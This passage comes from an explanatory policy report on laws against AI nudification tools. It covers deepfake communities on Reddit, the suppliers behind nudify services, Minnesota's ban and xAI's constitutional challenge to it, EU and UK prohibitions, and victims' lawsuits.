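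Some users clearly knew about the law. One explained that a prolific maker of LoRAs shared them only through torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers, "because he is American". Others moved to Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they believed the law did not apply to private groups there. When one user asked in October 2025 whether anybody had been arrested under the new American law, another said no. The threat of prosecution had changed how these people shared material but had not stopped them. They may have become less confident since, because the first conviction and several arrests came after the study ended.

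A letter to a nudify company would not affect people who already run models at home, but it might affect people who can't. The researchers counted responses to only 62 (0.4%) of the 17,702 comments asking someone to make a fake. The true share is probably higher because their software missed some replies, and other boards may answer requests more often. Still, someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate can't count on a stranger to make it, which is one reason to pay a commercial service.

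If commercial tools disappeared, some of their more determined customers would probably learn to make fakes themselves. Among users with a persistent name, 71 went from other activity to posting fakes during the study, and before that, 40 of them had interacted with someone who taught others or shared resources. The teaching may not have caused the change, because people who want to make fakes are also more likely to seek help. More than 95% of the comments were anonymous, so the named users may not be typical.

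The Reddit data suggest that commercial services could lose customers if referral rewards ended. Two-thirds of the users who mentioned a nudify service also posted a referral link, usually to earn free credits. In October 2025, the most-mentioned service changed its terms to let it end rewards and take away users' credits. Mentions of it soon fell sharply, and many of those that remained were complaints about lost credits.

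Medeiros and colleagues take this as a sign that a service provider can reduce promotion. But the company made the change itself, and nothing indicates that a regulator had asked for it. Some users also moved to other services. The episode suggests that much of the promotion depends on rewards, but a fall in mentions on Reddit doesn't show that fewer people made fake nudes.

### Which suppliers could make a difference

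Ding and colleagues compare current efforts against AI-made NCII to a game of whack-a-mole, in which one app or site disappears and another takes its place. Their answer is to look at everything that such a service depends on. They sort their 11 categories of technology by five roles:

- creation, which covers training datasets, generative models and the interfaces that let customers use them;
- distribution, through the sites and services where people share the images;
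- discovery, through deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores;
- infrastructure, which includes developer platforms and critical service providers; and
- payment processing.

The FTC sent its letters to companies in one of the 11 categories, interfaces. Most of the results in San Francisco involved companies in other categories, such as registrars and app stores. Nudify sites widely use Amazon, Cloudflare and Google log-ins, which suggests that one supplier often serves many nudify companies. A supplier's decision can therefore affect more tools than an operator's.

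The map doesn't show which supplier matters most. Ding and colleagues built it from more than a hundred reports, studies, laws and other documents, and did not measure what happens when a part is removed. They recommend research on the effects of intervening in one part, including side effects on the others.

The little evidence available suggests that operators can replace some suppliers more easily than others. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai, which turned to cryptocurrency after losing ordinary card payments. They also review earlier research in which websites that lost advertising or payment services found substitutes. That research covered many kinds of harmful content, though, and a teenager with a bank card may be much less willing to buy cryptocurrency than a committed member of a deepfake forum. A nudify company that lost card payments could therefore lose its casual customers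 even if its site survived.

State attorneys general tried this kind of pressure in August 2025, when they wrote to search and payment companies. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* describes the letters as a call to commit to limiting deepfake pornography. No published study has measured what the letters achieved.

Section 3 gives the FTC little direct power over most of these suppliers. A registrar or card processor doesn't become a covered platform by serving one, and the Act doesn't require it to drop a customer that has no removal form. If the FTC won an injunction against an operator, it could ask the court to direct hosting companies to disable the site, as a court did in the MyEx case. But the operator could avoid such an order by adding a removal form, and its suppliers would then have no reason under Section 3 to stop serving it.

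## Laws that ban the tools themselves

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first US state to ban nudify tools outright. The ban took effect on 1 August, but two months later a federal appeals court put it on hold while xAI, the company behind Grok, challenges it under the First Amendment. Such a law avoids the FTC's main difficulties, because nobody has to decide whether a tool is a covered platform, and offering a removal form is no defence. But it restricts which pictures software may produce, and xAI argues that the Constitution doesn't allow such a broad restriction.

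### Making, supplying and suing

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a nudify site on Monday and posts the resulting image on a social network on Thursday. If the law bans making such images, he is liable on Monday, even if he never shares the picture. If the law bans supplying the tool, the site's operator is also liable on Monday. Under the Take It Down Act, he commits no crime until Thursday, and the social network has no duty to act until the colleague reports the picture.

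Lawmakers can let victims sue whoever makes or shares the pictures or supplies the tools. A victim then doesn't have to wait for a prosecutor or the FTC to act, but she must discover the picture, identify someone to sue and usually find a lawyer.

Minnesota banned the supply of nudify tools and allowed victims to sue the suppliers. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators, but Minnesota was the first to prohibit the technology outright.

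### What Minnesota prohibited

Three women testified for the bill in February 2026. The same man had nudified pictures of all three. Jessica Guistolise told a House committee that he had been a friend for over 20 years and had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. She didn't know where the nudified images were, so a right to have them removed would have been of little use to her. The man had done the same to more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while trying to recover and help notify the others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts the women's testimony.

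The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable individual that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that individual. The law uses the definition of "intimate part" in Minnesota's criminal code, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

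Minnesota's definition is wider than the federal one, which does not cover most of the bikini pictures that users requested from Grok. Its list of body parts includes the inner thigh, and none of the parts has to be bare. A person can also be identifiable from personal information displayed with the image, such as a name in a caption.

The law bans anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image, and from nudifying an image for them. It also bans advertising or promoting such a service, which could make people who post referral links for nudify sites liable, as well as the sites themselves. A clause in the law leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a platform that only carries such posts may have a defence.

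Minnesota's law does not punish customers, and it applies whether or not anyone shares the image. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the state Attorney General's Office, describes a ban on publishing nudified images, but the statute doesn't mention publication.

One exemption covers software that requires a user's "technical skill", meaning that a human creator substantially applies individual skill and judgment in directing the output. Photoshop used by a skilled retoucher should qualify. An AI model that people download and run at home is harder to classify. Installing it may take considerable skill, but the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, and typing a short instruction requires very little. Sites that distribute such models could therefore face claims that the Take It Down Act does not allow.

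The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, more than nine times the maximum penalty cited in the FTC's letters. The person shown can sue for up to three times their actual losses, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. The statute directs the penalty money towards services for crime victims, although the legislature later changed some details of the grants (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*).

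### The lawsuit so far

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company said it had no objection to a ban on sharing fake nudes of real people without their consent, but that Minnesota had gone much further, according to Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*. It asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and to stop Ellison from enforcing it.

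Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July. In *Order* (Frank, 2026), he wrote that the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm it feared was not immediate. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law against xAI during the lawsuit. He again cited the delay and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning injury that money cannot later repair. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not decide whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex".

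By then xAI had already changed its product. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company told the court it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added location controls. xAI also said that moderation of image-editing requests from the state had increased by more than 10%. So a well-known company with American assets responded to the law within weeks. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* found that Grok refused the station's test requests, while some other apps still made explicit images.

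The federal government sided with xAI in August, filing a statement of interest that compared the Minnesota law with federal laws on the same kind of harm, according to *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit* (Mealey's, 2026). The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* also describes the filing as support for the company. The Justice Department prosecutes people under the Take It Down Act, so it seems to prefer punishing publication over banning tools.

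In September, Frank refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026). The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). No later ruling in the appeal appears to have been reported.

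The order is a modestly good sign for xAI. In February the same court refused to suspend a Minnesota law on election deepfakes because a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI's three-month delay evidently troubled the judges less. Courts normally consider the strength of a challenge before they suspend a law, but the order gave no reasons, so nobody can tell which of xAI's arguments, if any, persuaded the judges.

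### Is the tool speech?

Minnesota Attorney General Ellison mainly argues that the state is regulating a machine. His office borrowed a comparison from a 2024 appeals court ruling on software that breaks copyright locks: selling lock picks for burgling bookshops is not expression, even though the burglar may want to read the books. On this view, any expression in a Grok picture belongs to the user who asked for it, and xAI has no speech at stake.

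xAI replied that it could defend its users' rights. When a law is so broad that it suppresses a lot of protected speech, courts sometimes let one party challenge it on behalf of others. Ellison's office objected that xAI can hardly represent people who nudify pictures when it bans them from its service and has taken some to court.

That objection holds for people who make fake nudes of strangers, but xAI doesn't need to represent them. A user who wants a satirical picture of a bare-chested politician, and can no longer get one from Grok, shares the company's interest in defeating the law.

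The company also cited a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A state can suppress speech by burdening the things people need to produce it, even when those things, like ink, aren't speech. Ellison's office answered that the newspaper in that case was speaking, whereas xAI only supplies a service to people who might speak. If the courts accept this distinction, they may never reach the other arguments. The distinction would also let states restrict much creative software without any First Amendment review, which may make judges reluctant to adopt it.

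### Does the law depend on what the picture shows?

Courts treat a law as content-based if it singles out speech for its message or subject. Such a law must normally survive strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

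xAI's argument is simple. Grok may add a hat to a photograph of a stranger but may not bare her breasts, so whether the company broke the law depends on the content of the picture.

Ellison's office called the law content-neutral because it aims to prevent sexual victimisation and does not favour one idea over another. The law treats a nudified politician and a nudified pop star alike. The office also cited Supreme Court decisions holding that nudity is not inherently expressive, and that a rule can require officials to look at speech and still be content-neutral.

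xAI probably has the better of this point. The state has shown that its law is neutral between viewpoints, but a law can be content-based without taking sides, and this one applies only to pictures of a particular subject. Minnesota's own Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny in 2020 to a state law against sharing private sexual images without consent.

That 2020 case, *Minnesota v. Casillas*, helps both sides. The law was upheld, which shows that legislation on NCII can survive strict scrutiny. But Ellison's office cited the decision to support its claim that "revenge porn" has no constitutional protection, and the passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) contradicts this. The court declined to create a new category of unprotected speech and upheld the law because the legislature had drafted it narrowly.

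### How much lawful material does it cover?

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thinks nudify apps are bad and that people should shun those who use them, but he objects to how the law was drafted. He argues that legislators ignored a model they already had, the law the court approved in 2020, which targeted a narrow class of harmful images and exempted cases unlikely to cause harm. He also objects to defending the new law as a measure against child abuse material, because that material is already illegal and nothing in the new law is limited to pictures of minors. He suggests that Minnesota's law might have survived if it had targeted only AI-made images of child abuse.

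The complaint's best-known example is an AI picture that President Trump posted of himself, the vice president, cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. xAI argued that Minnesota's law bans the picture because it shows the "breast" of several men. According to Fortune (2026), the company also objected that the law covers images that the person shown consented to or even made. Minnesota Attorney General's Office filings say xAI also complained that the law has no exception for political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious material.

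Ellison's office answered that parody is exempt because nobody would believe it shows the person's real body. It added that people who want a shirtless strongman can make one in Photoshop. It also argued that using AI to put a clothed man into a Speedo injures his dignity in a way that photographing a competitive swimmer in one does not.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If parody is fully exempt, a satirist does not need to resort to Photoshop. The realism test also depends on whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person, so an absurd scene with a convincing chest might still fail it. The office argued that the Speedo picture is covered, which makes it harder to explain why the Reflecting Pool picture would not be.

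On consent, Ellison's office replied that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true, but it doesn't address every harmless use. A fitness app that shows a customer how his own bare chest might look after six months of training would seem to violate the law, even though he asked for the picture.

The legislators argue that such uses matter very little compared with the harm. Jess Hanson, the bill's author in the House, called nudification "an indefensible tool of AI" in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). She said the victims were overwhelmingly women and children, and that the tool had caused child sexual abuse material to surge by 26,000%. The percentage appears to come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which counted 3,440 AI-made abuse videos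 in 2025 and 13 the year before. It covers only the AI-made videos the charity found, not all abuse material, and nudify tools cannot account for all of those videos.

Her broader point has more legal weight than the statistic. xAI challenged the law on its face, meaning in all its applications rather than in one case. To win, it must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to the legitimate ones. Ellison's office pointed out that xAI had offered a handful of examples and no figures on how often users make them. The company did supply figures on misuse, saying it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to 244 arrests. xAI's few unusual examples may not be substantial compared with that much misuse.

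xAI also objected that a company is liable however hard it tries to prevent misuse. The law doesn't require intent or knowledge and has no safe harbour, a provision that protects companies which take specified precautions. If users got 100,000 forbidden pictures past a company's filters, the maximum penalty would be $50 billion, according to the complaint's arithmetic, which TechSpot reported. Ellison's office answered that xAI knows how to detect misuse, can switch the feature off and shouldn't escape responsibility for the predictable results of its own product.

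Courts could impose penalties far below the maximum. But a company facing unlimited liability for mistakes will block many lawful pictures to be safe, and the increase in moderation that xAI reported in Minnesota may already include some lawful pictures.

### Would a narrower law work?

Even a broad law can survive strict scrutiny if no less restrictive law would be as effective. xAI proposed relying on Minnesota's existing deepfake law and the Take It Down Act, both of which concern sharing images. Ellison's office compared that to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. Those laws help only after someone sees the image and either finds a platform willing to remove it or identifies a culprit within a court's reach. The office cited testimony from the anti-violence group RAINN that more than half of victims don't know who made the images.

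Molly Kelley, who also testified for the bill, told FOX 9 that the harm occurs when someone creates the image, so existing laws do not prevent it. If the courts agree, they can't treat a law against sharing the images as an equally effective substitute.

But Minnesota also has to explain why it didn't pass a narrower ban on tools. At the August hearing, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said the state could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution or by adding a safe harbour, The Next Web reported. Focusing on distribution would give up the state's main aim, but focusing on consent or adding a safe harbour would not. Minnesota could ban companies from offering tools for undressing people without their consent, require general image editors to have reasonable safeguards, and exempt political satire. Such a law would still apply when the image is made.

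A nudify company would have trouble using those exceptions, because it cannot claim reasonable safeguards against nudification when that is what it sells. The exceptions would benefit satirists, customers who edit pictures of themselves, and companies whose filters occasionally fail. The state has strong arguments for acting early, but they do not justify covering those people too.

### Bans in Europe and Britain

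The European Union wrote a narrower ban. In 2026 it amended the AI Act, its general regulation on artificial intelligence, to prohibit AI systems that make nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people or child sexual abuse material. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the ban in May and gave companies until 2 December to comply.

Under that agreement, a company may not offer an AI system for the purpose of making such images, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against them. The agreement also prohibits using a system to make them. The EU therefore included the two things that xAI says are missing in Minnesota, a consent condition and some protection for companies that take precautions, though a dedicated nudify site would gain little from either. Fines for prohibited practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual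 turnover, whichever is higher.

Britain first targeted the people who use these tools. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought these offences into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. Unlike the Take It Down Act, they apply to someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody.

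Police must still find the person who made an image, and he may have left no trace outside his own phone. In December 2025, UK ministers announced that they would also ban the tools, and they chose the Crime and Policing Bill to create an offence of supplying them. They described the tools to be banned as those designed to make nonconsensual intimate images. That wording fits a nudify site much better than a general chatbot, whose developer can point to many other purposes.

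The EU and Britain protect free expression but have no equivalent of American First Amendment doctrine. Their courts ask more openly whether a restriction is proportionate to the harm. If an American legislature copied the European text, the law would be easier to defend, but it would still face much of xAI's challenge because a ban that depends on what a picture shows is content-based.

### What victims can do in court

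The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, but the bill still needs to pass the House and get the president's signature to become law. It would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those responsible for making or sharing them. That would remove the doubt about whether the 2022 law on intimate images covers fakes.

The bill mainly targets people who knowingly make or spread a particular fake. A victim could clearly sue the classmate who posted her picture, though she could collect damages only if he had money. A claim against the company that sold him the picture would be less certain, because the company could argue that its software handled the order and nobody there knew who she was. Minnesota avoids that problem by making the company liable without proof of knowledge.

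Some victims have sued developers without waiting for Congress. Five children are plaintiffs in a class action against xAI in California, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of a larger group with similar claims, which can make a case affordable when no single victim could pay for it. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reported in July that new plaintiffs had joined and that Stability AI was also a defendant. The plaintiffs say the two companies' tools were used to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

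Stability AI develops the Stable Diffusion image models, on which many nudify services run. If the claims against it succeed, victims could seek money from a known company when the nudify site is untraceable. Stability AI's link to the harm is less direct than xAI's, since other people may have modified the model, built the site and ordered the picture, while xAI runs Grok itself and can change what it produces.

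The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations and persuade a judge that their claims are similar enough to try together. A 2025 ruling by a federal court in Florida may help them, because it found that an AI chatbot app was a product that could give rise to a product liability claim. Ellison's office cites that ruling for a different purpose. Two Arkansas families filed separate suits against xAI in July 2026 over images of daughters under 15, and a British member of Parliament has sued the company over fakes of herself. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, many times more than any penalty the FTC is likely to win from a nudify site.

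### One site under six laws

A hypothetical site sells fake nudes for $1 each. It has no gallery, sends each picture only to the customer who ordered it and then deletes its own copy. After receiving a letter from the FTC, it added a working removal form. Its owner lives outside the United States and Europe but has customers in both.

| Law | What would be unlawful | Who could act | What would end the violation |
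|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, Section 3 | Probably nothing, now that the site has a form | The FTC | The form already has |
| Minnesota's ban, if the courts lift the injunction and uphold it | Letting users nudify pictures, and advertising the service | The attorney general and the person shown | Switching off the feature |
| EU AI Act | Offering the system in the EU | National regulators | Withdrawing it from the EU |
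| English offence of creating an image | The customer's order | Police and prosecutors | The customer stopping |
| British supply offence, as ministers described it | Supplying the tool | Police and prosecutors | Withdrawing it from Britain |
| DEFIANCE Act, if enacted | Mainly what the customer does | The person shown | A judgment against the customer, though the site could continue |

xAI requested the current injunction, and a different company might not be able to rely on it. If the Eighth Circuit upholds the law, the site's owner might try blocking visitors from Minnesota, as xAI did with the feature in Grok. That might not be enough, because the statute gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction if the person suing lives in the state, and it doesn't limit "user" to Minnesotans. A woman in Minneapolis could argue that the site is liable for a fake ordered by a customer in Wisconsin, although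 the owner would dispute whether Minnesota can regulate a sale made elsewhere.

An owner abroad could ignore an order under any of these laws, at least for a while. But if the law banned the tool itself, adding a form for removal requests would not satisfy a court. A registrar, hosting company or card processor that received a copy of the order would know that the service was illegal, even if its owner answered removal requests promptly.
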